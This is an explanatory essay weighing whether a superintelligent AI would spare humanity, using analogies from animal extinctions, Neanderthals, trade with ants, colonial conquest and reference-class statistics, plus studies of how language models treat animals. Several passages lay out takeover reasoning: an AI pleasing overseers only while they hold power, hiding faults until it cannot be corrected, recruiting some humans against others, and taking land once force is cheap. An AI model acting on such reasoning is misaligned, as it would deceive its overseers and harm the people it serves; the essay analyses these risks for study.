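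Christiano also argued that a mind with many diverse preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If an AI has *n* independent preferences and each has a probability *p* of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a million, the probability is about 63% with a million preferences but only 0.1% with a thousand. The result therefore depends on how many preferences are independent, and a single training process might give an AI a million preferences that are all correlated.

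The last question is whether training resembles the pressures that made humans kind. Christiano pointed out that developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward the AIs for being helpful and considerate. This encourages kindness more directly than evolution did. The counterargument he found most persuasive was that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become smarter. An AI clever enough to work out when kindness would benefit it would no longer need to be kind by habit. Christiano thought this would remove kindness only if being kind were a disadvantage in training.

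Another difference, which may matter more, is that humans have power over an AI in training. They decide how it will change and can switch it off, so training rewards it for being considerate to those who have power over it. Human parents, by contrast, care for infants who have no such power. An AI could learn to please its overseers very well without learning anything about how to treat beings that can't reward it.

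Yudkowsky and Soares later restated their side on If Anyone Builds It. They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't 95% nice, since it could be acting that way for many reasons that would stop applying if it became much more powerful. They also distinguish an AI that has all human values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of them. The first might set aside a small, pleasant corner of the universe for people. The second might care about "people" but count every animal as a person, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. To show how much one missing value can matter, they describe an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and makes everyone relive the same "best" day forever.

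These examples show that an AI could care about humans in ways that do them little good, but not how likely that is. Yudkowsky and Soares count the ways that caring could go wrong, but training doesn't make them all equally likely. An AI that learned the idea of kindness from human writing is much more likely to have learned something close to the usual meaning than a version that includes worms. It is harder to say whether the AI would act on that idea or only understand it.

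### How language models weigh animals' interests

Animals can't rate a chatbot's answers or retrain it, so how it treats them gives some indication of how it treats beings without power. Jotautaitė and colleagues showed 17 language models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur far more often than meat, as people in the West also tend to.

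In another experiment, four models had apparently picked up the habits of the meat paradox. When told to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals, they refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. For pigs, cows and chickens they usually complied, and in 54% of the answers they used euphemisms or distancing language.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also compared seven models with human adults on existing psychological tests.

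| Test | Human adults | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with speciesist views (1 to 7) | About 3.6 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| One human or up to 100 dogs or pigs | Strongly favour the human | Favour the human even more strongly |
| A human or a chimpanzee with equal mental capacity | Favour the human | No preference |
| A human or a chimpanzee with greater mental capacity | Favour the human | Five favour the chimpanzee, two have no preference |

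The models seem to give less weight to species than people do, and more to mental capacity. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people give humans more protection than animals even when the animals have greater cognitive capacities. Someone who worries about animals might prefer the models' attitude, but a superintelligence that shared it would be dangerous for humans, because by that standard the superintelligence would matter more than anyone else.

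The evidence for this is tentative. The dilemmas emphasised mental capacity, and the models might have given the same weight to any other feature emphasised in its place. The tests were probably also in the models' training data, and the models are all now several generations old.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models as travel agents. The models booked outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. For someone who wanted an authentic spectacle in Seville, for instance, a model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. The researchers used 13 such scenarios and varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, which gave 156 bookings or refusals per model.

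An agent that chose at random would have avoided harmful outings 65% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, with two as low as 19%. The researchers had deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to the customer's request, so an agent that simply tried to match the request well would score below 65%. Nobody has tested human travel agents on the same requests, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

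The models' scores rose by an average of 48 percentage points when their instructions said they worked for a company that cared about "the people, animals, and places" its trips affected. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The models could evidently identify the harmful outings, but most of them used that ability only when an employer seemed to want it. They were also more careful about activities for which cruelty is a large part of the public discussion, though 13 scenarios are too few to be sure of the pattern. In both respects, their behavior followed what people around them cared about, and a superintelligence in control of the world would have no employer whose concerns it could follow.

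### Testing an AI on weaker agents

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose judging an AI by how it treats less capable agents. Their "Shepherd Test", modelled on how humans treat animals, scores four things from 0 to 1:

- how far the AI uses weaker agents for its own goals
- how far it controls what they do
- how much it cares for them when it gains nothing by it
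- how much priority it gives to its own survival.

To pass, an AI must score well above 0.5 on use, control and self-preservation, show care within a limited range, and be able to justify its behaviour. An AI that devoted itself entirely to helping the weak would fail. Passing is therefore more a warning than evidence of safety, since it means that the AI has begun to treat others as humans treat livestock and pets. Bouneffouf and colleagues call this threshold potentially dangerous, but they also say that an AI that passed would avoid "domesticating" humans, which is hard to reconcile with requiring high scores for use and control.

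The proposal is conceptual and includes no tests of any system. Its most practical suggestion is a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet. The main robot earns rewards only for running the house well. Researchers could watch whether it still helps the pet reach its charger. This would be more informative than asking the robot whether it likes pets, because it would have to give something up to help.

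Asking an AI whether it cares is a weak test because an uncaring AI that wanted people's approval would usually give the same answer as a caring one. Suppose a caring AI gives a kind answer 99% of the time and an uncaring one does so 95% of the time. If the two are considered equally likely at the start, a kind answer raises the chance that the AI cares from 50% to only 51%, while an unkind answer lowers it to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an unkind answer can reveal more than a kind one.

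Observing an AI's behavior is informative only if the AI doesn't suspect it is being tested. Brazilek and colleagues had another model check 3,120 transcripts for signs that the AI travel agents knew they were in an experiment, and it found none. But an AI can suspect a test without writing that down, and a superintelligence would be much harder to fool.

Even a perfectly disguised test would differ from the real situation in who holds power. Experimenters who give a robot control over a toy or a simulated pet can still stop it if it behaves badly. They can't safely test how it would treat humans who had no way to stop it, because if it treated them badly, nobody could correct the mistake.

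## Ecological dependence, competition and the ability to bargain

An AI that gave humans no weight might still spare them for selfish reasons. It might need them, it might want different resources from the ones they use, or it might gain more from bargaining than from fighting. On each of these points, the position of humans facing a superintelligence differs from that of animals facing humans in a way that weakens the inference from one case to the other. Some of these differences suggest that humans would do better than animals have, and others that they would do worse.

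### Why humans can't do without nature

Humans harm themselves if they damage nature too much. They need crops, soil to grow them in, and a breathable, fairly stable atmosphere. About three-quarters of the world's main food crops produce more when insects or other animals pollinate them. Most would still produce something without pollinators, so losing every pollinator would probably cut total crop production by less than a tenth. But many fruits and nuts would become scarce.

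People often discover this dependence too late. In the 1990s, Indian farmers began treating cattle with diclofenac, a cheap painkiller that poisons any vulture that eats a treated carcass. More than 95% of the vultures died. Carcasses then lay rotting, and the feral dogs that fed on them spread rabies. Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan (2024) compared districts with good vulture habitat to districts without it, and estimated that the loss of the vultures caused about 500,000 extra human deaths between 2000 and 2005. India banned the drug for livestock in 2006, but the vultures have barely recovered.

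Governments acted sooner to protect the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1987 they agreed to cut the chemicals from refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying it, and substitutes made the agreement much easier to keep. An AI would have less reason to protect the ozone layer, because it can't get skin cancer. More ultraviolet light would make some of its plastics brittle, but it could use other materials.

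An AI with its own power stations and factories would therefore lack one of the reasons humans have for restraint. It could let the soil wash away and the pollinators die without losing anything it needed. This makes the animal record a little too reassuring, because some of what looks like human kindness to nature is self-interest. But self-interest has protected working ecosystems much better than particular species. People barely noticed the loss of most of the species they wiped out, so most species have had little of this protection.

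### How long an AI would need people

Current AI depends on people far more than people depend on bees. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too. The electricity grid needs staff and spare parts. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Much of the knowledge this requires is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI could practise this work before turning on people, but people would notice it running a chip factory more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

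That last point is weaker than it looks. An AI might not have to practise in secret, since companies would gladly pay for it to learn.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes watching for the moment when a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, which she considers plausible within 5 to 10 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate the date and explain that self-sufficient AIs would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories themselves, and repair whatever broke. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

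Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robots. Delivery robots worked well six years ago but have spread much more slowly than Lee expected, and he doubts anyone is close to building a robot as cheap and durable as a human body. Cotra thinks robots are useless for most jobs mainly because the AI that controls them is bad, and that AI is improving quickly. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and design tiny self-copying machines instead. Lee's caution is reasonable because robotics has often fallen short of forecasts, but his examples come from a period when only humans were designing the robots.

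Until then, AIs would need some people, but far from all of them. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of humanity. The true number may be higher, since engineers need farmers and doctors. But an AI that needed only some people would have a selfish reason to protect only those people. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra worries about the number shrinking to thousands or hundreds, because an AI might then be able to coerce enough people or find enough willing helpers.

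An AI that depends on humans to keep it running gives them an advantage that few animals ever had. Humans never relied on gorillas to survive, for example. Working horses did have this advantage, but they lost it when machines replaced them. The human advantage is also temporary, and it would end just as the AI became most dangerous.

### Would an indifferent AI leave living things alone?

Soares argues that even a self-sufficient AI would use the Earth's plants and animals for energy if it were truly indifferent to them. Burning them would let it do everything else slightly faster, as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. A small head start could matter to an AI that wanted to reach distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying them out of reach.

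Soares recalled, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of living matter gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. This is roughly right for land. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. The Earth absorbs that much energy from the Sun in about two days, and the Sun emits it in about 50 millionths of a second. The fuel might therefore be worth having for an AI still confined to Earth, but it would add almost nothing for one that already captured the Sun's output.

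But an indifferent AI doesn't need a large gain, because it sees no loss to weigh against it. Soares gives two reasons that don't depend on burning anything. People might build a rival superintelligence, and the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky estimates that an AI would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach Earth. The same share of the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, $170 billion at the time, would be about $77. Rich people give away far more than that, but to things they care about, and nobody can count on getting $77 from Arnault just because he could afford it.

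The comparison is a good argument against the view that the solar system's size alone will keep humans safe. It doesn't show that an AI would care too little about humans to give up the resources they need, which is the question Christiano and Soares argued about. Yudkowsky himself points out that very little caring would be enough. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

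### Niche overlap and competitive exclusion

A species' niche is the set of resources and conditions it needs, such as food, warmth and places to breed. Two species compete when their niches overlap and there isn't enough of what they share for both. In the extreme case, where both depend on the same scarce resource in the same way, the species that uses it even slightly better will eventually displace the other. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion.

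The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated this in the 1930s with *Paramecium*, single-celled animals that eat microbes. When he grew two species together on the same food, one died out. When he paired the losing species with a third that fed mostly at the bottom of the tube, both survived. Barred owls are excluding spotted owls much as Gause's winning species excluded its rival.

An AI doesn't eat wheat or drink milk, so it would compete with humans less directly than humans competed with wolves for sheep. This difference favours humans, but an AI might still need flat land for solar panels, water for cooling, and copper and iron for machines.

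A small overlap is safe only if the competitor stays small. Suppose the planet could feed *K* people with no AI on it, and that each unit of the AI's economy takes up a fraction *a* of what one person needs. If there are *H* people and *A* units of AI economy, a standard model of competition gives the growth of the human population as

d*H*/d*t* = *rH*(1 − (*H* + *aA*)/*K*),

where *r* is how fast people would multiply if they had plenty of everything. The population settles at *K* − *aA*, or at zero if *aA* is larger than *K*. With *K* at 10 billion and *a* at one-thousandth, an economy of a trillion units would leave room for 9 billion people, and one of 10 trillion units would leave room for none.

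In nature, a species often runs short of something only it needs before it crowds out its neighbours, so they coexist. A shortage of chips might limit an AI in the same way for a while. But a technological species can keep widening its niche. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that humans evolved on the surface with no particular interest in what lies a hundred metres down, but dug enormous mines because they wanted metal.

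An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. His argument is a good reason to expect that somebody will build an ambitious AI, but not that every AI will be ambitious. Humans might do well alongside a modest AI that was strong enough to restrain the ambitious ones.

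### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the best-known case of humans competing with a species much like themselves. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading through Europe. Both species made fire and complex tools and hunted large animals such as horses and reindeer, so their niches overlapped heavily.

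Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which don't exclude one another.

Sudden cold spells around the time the Neanderthals died out would have reduced the game they hunted, but they had already survived several ice ages. William Banks and colleagues (2008) modelled where Neanderthals and modern humans could live. They found that the Neanderthals' range shrank during a mild phase, when the climate would have let it grow, and attributed this to competition with modern humans.

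Genetic evidence suggests that Neanderthals had only a few thousand breeding adults, scattered in groups that often inbred. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated such populations and found that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and random bad years could together have driven them extinct, even without *Homo sapiens*. This makes their extinction less surprising, but it doesn't explain why they died out when they did, after living in small groups for so long.

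Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get 1 to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues (2024) date most of the interbreeding to between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Some Neanderthals may therefore have joined the larger *Homo sapiens* population and left descendants in it. The late Neanderthals whose DNA researchers have sequenced show no clear sign of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestors, so most of the known gene flow was from Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens*.

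Axel Timmermann (2020) simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* in a changing climate and reproduced the Neanderthals' extinction realistically only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting food. The result depends on how he represented that advantage, which nobody can measure directly.

Competition with modern humans probably contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, and their small populations made them less able to withstand it. Archaeologists have found no evidence of a war of extermination, and the Neanderthals could have died out without one. A population of 10,000 that shrank by 0.2% a year would be gone in about 4,600 years, too slowly for anyone to notice in their lifetime.

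The extinction of the Neanderthals is only a partial analogy for AI. Neanderthals lived in small, isolated groups, while humans today number more than eight billion and are widely connected. An AI wouldn't hunt the same animals as humans, but it also couldn't absorb human families into its own population. The gap in ability between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* was also much smaller than the gap between humans and a superintelligence would be. Still, the Neanderthals' extinction suggests that a species may not survive competition with another even when the two have similar intelligence and can interbreed. Nobody knows whether Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* traded, or whether they could understand each other well enough to try.

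### Why people don't trade with ants

Humans could at least talk to an AI, which they can't do with ants. A common reply to the suggestion that a superintelligence might trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks people who say this wrongly assume that ants have nothing to offer, or nothing that people couldn't simply take. Ants could do work that nobody can take by force, such as cleaning the inside of pipes and the outside of skyscrapers, chasing pests off crops, looking for leaks behind walls, or leaving the kitchen when asked.

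She estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria.

1. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms.
2. That much sugar costs about $3. The ants would need more than bare subsistence to give up foraging, so she allows $5 a day.
3. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it takes three weeks over a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day.
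4. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams.
5. So the colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour.

The numbers are rough, but they probably favor the humans. A million ants that eat 2 kilograms a day could presumably carry much more than 70 grams, so a smaller colony that eats less might be enough. Grace also chose a job at which ants have one of their smallest advantages.

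She concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell an ant what to do or promise it a reward, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. This barrier wouldn't exist between humans and an AI. A superintelligence might have ideas that humans couldn't follow, but simple deals don't require them. People and ants would both gain, for example, if people could offer ants a plate of honey to leave the house.

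Some evidence for her view comes from the greater honeyguide, a wild African bird that leads people to bees' nests. People break open the nest for the honey, and the bird eats the wax. In Mozambique, honey hunters use a special call to ask for help. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) found that the call raised the chance that a bird would guide them from about a third to two-thirds, and roughly tripled their chance of finding a nest. Better communication made the exchange more successful, despite the huge gap in intelligence between people and birds.

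The honeyguide is in a weak bargaining position, though. Brian Wood and colleagues (2014) reported that Hadza hunters in Tanzania often burn or bury leftover comb so that the bird stays hungry and keeps guiding. The bird can't make them leave it a fair share. In parts of Africa where people now keep hives or buy sugar, they have mostly stopped hunting with honeyguides.

Dogs are a harder case for Grace's argument. They understand commands and rewards, and many people would gladly give a dog something it wants in exchange for not barking at the postman. People do train dogs with treats, but they also own them. Being able to communicate with people made dogs more useful but did not give them the power to refuse.

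### A party with nothing to sell

Grace concedes that AI may eventually do everything that humans can, whereas ants can do many things that humans can't. Humans would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans who could talk to them. She adds that this might happen long after AI became very powerful, so people could have niche uses for some time. Even a creature with no skills could offer to move out of the way instead of being killed. The offer would help only if killing the creature took more effort than asking it to move, and humans asked to leave the Earth's surface would have nowhere to go.

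*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, is less hopeful about niche uses for humans. In chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. An AI that wanted a wider range of opinions could build minds that differed more than people do and used less energy.

Economists have a well-known reply, the law of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. Yudkowsky gives an example with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Sylvania is slower at making both. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

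The law of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone, and it assumes that both parties survive whatever happens. It doesn't guarantee the weaker party enough to live on. Feeding a horse can cost more than its work is worth, and *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never had the option of declining the deal and looking after themselves. A ruler who conquered Sylvania would still want its people to work efficiently, but would decide whether they ate.

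A simple inequality combines these objections. Let *V* be what human work saves the AI compared with its cheapest alternative, and *P* what it pays for the work. Let *R* be the value to the AI of the land and energy that humans use, and *F* the cost of taking them by force. A purely selfish AI would rather trade than take if

*V* − *P* > *R* − *F*.

Communication helps by making *V* larger than zero, but it can't keep *V* up once machines do the same work for less. If humans also had no way to resist, *F* would be close to zero, and the AI would do better by taking anything it had a use for. Suppose the work saves the AI 30 units, the workers cost 20, and their land is worth 100. Trading earns the AI 10, so however clearly the workers explain what they can do, it does better by taking the land unless force would cost more than 90.

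Humans would have their strongest bargaining position while AIs still needed them to run the power plants, since a fight could then ruin both sides. During that time, humans could demand guarantees about land, energy and their own freedom. An AI would have good reason to agree, but once it could run the plants itself, it would have no selfish reason to keep its word unless somebody could still punish it for breaking it. Several AIs that relied on contracts with one another might enforce contracts with humans too, for fear of weakening the rules that protected the AIs themselves, but they might also agree to make an exception for contracts with humans.

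## Choosing the comparison class

No animal has ever made a contract with a stronger species, so we can't learn from the animal record how often the stronger side would keep one. Any estimate of humanity's chances from past cases has a similar problem, because the choice of which cases to count can largely determine the result.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. An insurer might want to estimate how likely a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons is to die within ten years. It could use the death rate for 60-year-old men, for smokers or for marathon runners, and each would give a different estimate. It could look only at men who fit all three descriptions, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate. If it keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain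 only him, leaving no past cases from which to estimate a rate.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the problem arises whether probabilities are defined as frequencies or as degrees of belief, because people still need some objective reason to hold one degree of belief rather than another. It draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued in 2007 that every account of probability that offers useful guidance faces some version of the problem.

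Insurers can manage the problem of choosing a comparison class because they have many customers and can check which classes predicted deaths well last year. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce this problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Humanity's encounter with a superintelligence would be an individual case, with no earlier encounters to check a forecast against.

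### Survival rates from 0% to 98%

Humans are mammals, fairly large animals, and one of several human species that have lived on Earth. These classes have different survival rates.

| Class | Species | Still alive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals known since about 1500 | 6,904 | 6,791 | 98% |
| Land mammals of 45 to 100 kg, past 129,000 years | 98 | 67 | 68% |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more, same period | 57 | 11 | 19% |
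| Other kinds of human, same period | At least 5 | 0 | 0% |

The top row comes from the American Society of Mammalogists' *The Mammal Diversity Database* (2026). The next two rows come from Svenning and colleagues, whose count by body weight leaves out humans, sea mammals and species found only on islands.

The human row is the hardest to fill in. It includes the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, their close relatives in Asia, who are known mostly from DNA and a few fossils. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader’s Cave)* gives dates for three more species in Southeast Asia. The last known *Homo erectus* fossils are 108,000 to 117,000 years old, those of the tiny *Homo floresiensis* are 60,000 to 100,000 years old, and *Homo luzonensis* dates to about 67,000 years ago. There may have been others. *A Hominin Femur with Archaic Affinities from the Late Pleistocene* describes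 the number of such species as an "intractable" question, and *Evolution of Homo in the Middle and Late Pleistocene* also describes it as unclear.

Starting the count when *Homo sapiens* first appeared, perhaps 300,000 years ago, would probably add *Homo naledi*. Berger, Hawks and colleagues (2017) report in *Homo naledi and Pleistocene hominin evolution in subequatorial Africa* that *H. naledi* fossils from South Africa are between 236,000 and 335,000 years old.

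Survival may have been possible even though none of the five survived. Laplace's rule for small samples adds one imaginary survivor and one imaginary extinction before calculating the share that survived, which gives 1 in 7, or about 14%. The rule barely changes the share for the mammals in the top row, because there are thousands of them.

None of these percentages is the probability that humanity would survive a superintelligence. The 98% figure covers only about five centuries. If mammals kept dying out at the same rate for 129,000 years, fewer than 2% of species would be left, so the length of the period matters as much as the choice of animals. The list also includes about 1,500 species of bat, most of which have never had anything that humans wanted badly. The giant plant-eaters did have something people wanted badly, which was mostly their meat.

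The human row includes at least one species, *Homo erectus*, that *Homo sapiens* may never have met. *Disentangling isolated dental remains of Asian Pleistocene hominins and pongines* reports that *Homo sapiens* crossed the islands of Southeast Asia 63,000 to 73,000 years ago, more than 30,000 years after the last known *Homo erectus* there. Neanderthals and Denisovans did meet *Homo sapiens*, but both left some DNA in people alive today, so calling them extinct is slightly imprecise.

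The counts depend on how biologists define and classify species. The Mammal Diversity Database's *MDD Release Notes* (2026) record that the database stopped counting an Australian mouse as extinct in 2021, when it adopted a study that merged the mouse with a living species. The database also classed *Homo sapiens* as domestic until January 2024, when it limited that category to species that humans had domesticated through artificial selection and reclassified humans as wild.

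A species can also count as "still alive" when very little of it is left. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, had fallen to about 300 animals by the end of the 1970s. According to Artensterben's *2026* (2026), a German website's account of that year's Red List changes, there are now 2,000 to 3,000, living on about 0.04% of the species' original range. The numbat counts as a survivor in the table, just like the house mouse. Humans confined to 0.04% of the land outside Antarctica would have an area about the size of Croatia.

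### Thousands of species but only one dominant species

Humans dominated all 6,904 species behind the 98% figure, so those species aren't independent tests of how a dominant species behaves, and the figure is less precise than it looks.

Statisticians have a formula for samples like this. If the outcomes of any two of *n* cases have a correlation of *ρ* because they share a common influence, the sample is worth only about

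*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 6,904 species are worth about 10. Nobody can measure the true correlation, because that would require another dominant species to compare humans with.

Human choices about different species are correlated partly because of shared psychology. People in many countries like meat and find big-eyed animals appealing, so they treat different species in similar ways. The cases also share historical causes. Artensterben reports that more than 40 Australian mammal species have gone extinct since European settlement, and that introduced cats and foxes were among the main causes. Because those extinctions came largely from one colonisation and two predators, counting them as 40 separate pieces of evidence exaggerates how much we can learn from them about AI.

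Better counts of mammals would not solve this. The alternative is to look at other cases where one party was much stronger than another. Several have been suggested.

### Conquest and colonisation

In one respect, conquered peoples are a much better comparison for humanity than animals are, because they could talk, sign treaties and work out what was happening to them. But their conquerors were no more intelligent than they were. Europeans in the Americas had steel, horses and ocean-going ships, and brought diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that the population of the Americas fell by about 90% between 1492 and 1600, from roughly 60 million.

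The conquerors also had Indigenous allies. Tens of thousands of people who resented Aztec rule fought alongside about a thousand Spaniards to take the Aztec capital in 1521. An AI might likewise recruit some humans against others, a danger with few parallels in humanity's treatment of animals.

Most conquered peoples survived, but many lost their land and their right to govern themselves. Treaties protected them unevenly. The United States ratified more than 350 treaties with Native nations and broke many of them, though courts still enforce the rights that some of these treaties give those nations.

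The comparison with colonial conquest leaves out how far ahead a superintelligence would be. Māori fighters acquired muskets within a few decades of meeting Europeans and built earthworks that could withstand British artillery. Humans could not catch up with a superintelligence by buying what it had and learning to use it. Conquerors also usually wanted workers, taxes or converts, so they had reasons to keep people alive that an AI might lack. Colonial history would be a closer match if a government or company used obedient AI to dominate everyone else, because the motives would then be human.

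### Relations between other species

Some people who are less worried about AI look instead at how species in general get along, and argue that even those with conflicting interests mostly end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. In the Ethiopian highlands, for example, monkeys called geladas let wolves wander through their herds, though a wolf could easily take a young gelada. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues (2015) found that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of attempts among the geladas and 25% elsewhere. A wolf that attacked the young would presumably lose this advantage.

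Unlike the record of human conduct, this class includes many different stronger parties. It also supports the idea that although greater power makes it easier to wipe out a rival, it can also make it easier to live with one. For example, divers who could instantly kill any jellyfish that came near them would have less reason to rid the sea of jellyfish. We therefore can't tell from capability alone which option an AI would choose.

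The claim that most relations between species are harmless is weak evidence of how species treat each other when they meet. If there are 8 million species, there are about 32 trillion possible pairs, and nearly all of them never meet, so the share that ends in disaster must be tiny whatever happens in the rest. The relationships biologists can study are also mostly the ones that lasted, because where one species eliminated another long ago, only the winner is left to see.

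Species that have lived together for a long time have usually adapted to each other. A superintelligence would be more like a newly introduced species, such as the brown tree snake on Guam. Most introduced species either fail to establish themselves or do little damage, but this offers limited reassurance because a superintelligence would be far more powerful than a typical introduced species.

The argument about jellyfish also leaves out side-effect harm, since it concerns only deliberate killing.

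### Parents and infants

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton built on his remark about babies and their mothers by proposing that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also at the conference, disagreed with the framing and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

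Hinton's example shows that a large gap in ability is compatible with devoted care. An infant can't bargain, threaten or do any useful work, yet most parents give up sleep and money for it. But evolution produced that care, and an AI would have no such history. The comparison therefore shows what might happen if developers made an AI care in this way, but not how likely they are to succeed.

Parental care also has limits. Parents mostly look after their own children, and many in desperate poverty have abandoned newborns. In the eighteenth century, the foundling hospital in Paris took in thousands of babies a year. The instinct can also attach to the wrong target. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes a reed warbler's eggs out of the nest, and the warbler feeds the cuckoo anyway. An AI with an imperfect copy of maternal instinct might care for something that resembled a human only in the ways its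 training had rewarded.

Most children also grow up and take over their own lives, but humans might always be infants compared with a superintelligence. This is close to Sparrow's complaint about friendly AI and probably part of what Li objected to.

### Humans build AI, but animals didn't build humans

A more basic objection applies to every comparison class in which the weaker party did not shape the stronger one. Gorillas had no influence over what humans would want, but humans choose the data an AI trains on, test the result and can refuse to release it. If they do this well, how humans treat gorillas is irrelevant to how a superintelligence would treat humans.

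The usual reply is that developers don't write an AI's goals line by line. A large language model contains billions of numbers. Training software scores the model's output, adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they don't set the numbers themselves and can only partly interpret them afterwards. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants high scores might behave the same way throughout training.

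Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which selected humans for having children, though humans went on to invent contraception. The comparison shows how a process that selects for results can produce a mind with other goals. But developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a model for problems halfway through training, change the scoring and start again.

The reply therefore shows only that developers' control is incomplete. Animal breeding is a better comparison. Belyaev got tamer foxes by choosing which ones bred, but he also got floppy ears, which he hadn't selected for. This comparison puts humans in the breeder's position and AI in the fox's, reversing the usual roles. It is still incomplete, because breeders shaped animals less capable than themselves. Gorillas did face a more capable species, but they hadn't shaped it. No past case involves a designer whose creation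 became far more capable than the designer.

Designers can also learn from failures. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's argument that AI systems will probably have smaller failures before any that could cause extinction, and that people will presumably learn from the smaller ones. Shah thought things had about a 90% chance of going well by default. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how a future system might fail. Shah's argument is strongest if progress is gradual and developers fix the cause of each failure, and much weaker if they fix only the symptom or if an AI can hide its faults until it is too powerful to correct.

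### What AI systems can show directly

People can now study AI systems directly, so they don't have to rely on the animal analogy to learn what training produces. Bayes' rule can combine the two kinds of evidence. The analogy supplies the starting odds that humanity will survive, and each new observation multiplies those odds by how many times more likely that observation is if humanity will survive than if it won't.

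Suppose three people unwisely take their starting probabilities from the table, then see evidence that is ten times as likely if humanity will survive as if it won't.

| Starting probability of survival | After the evidence |
|---|---|
| 98% | 99.8% |
| 68% | 96% |
| 19% | 71% |

The gap between the most and least hopeful estimates shrinks from 79 percentage points to 29. Evidence that was a hundred times as likely would bring all three estimates above 95%. Strong direct evidence, whether good or bad, can therefore make the choice of reference class much less important. But no evidence could change the estimate of someone who started at 0% because no other kind of human survived, which is a good reason not to start there.

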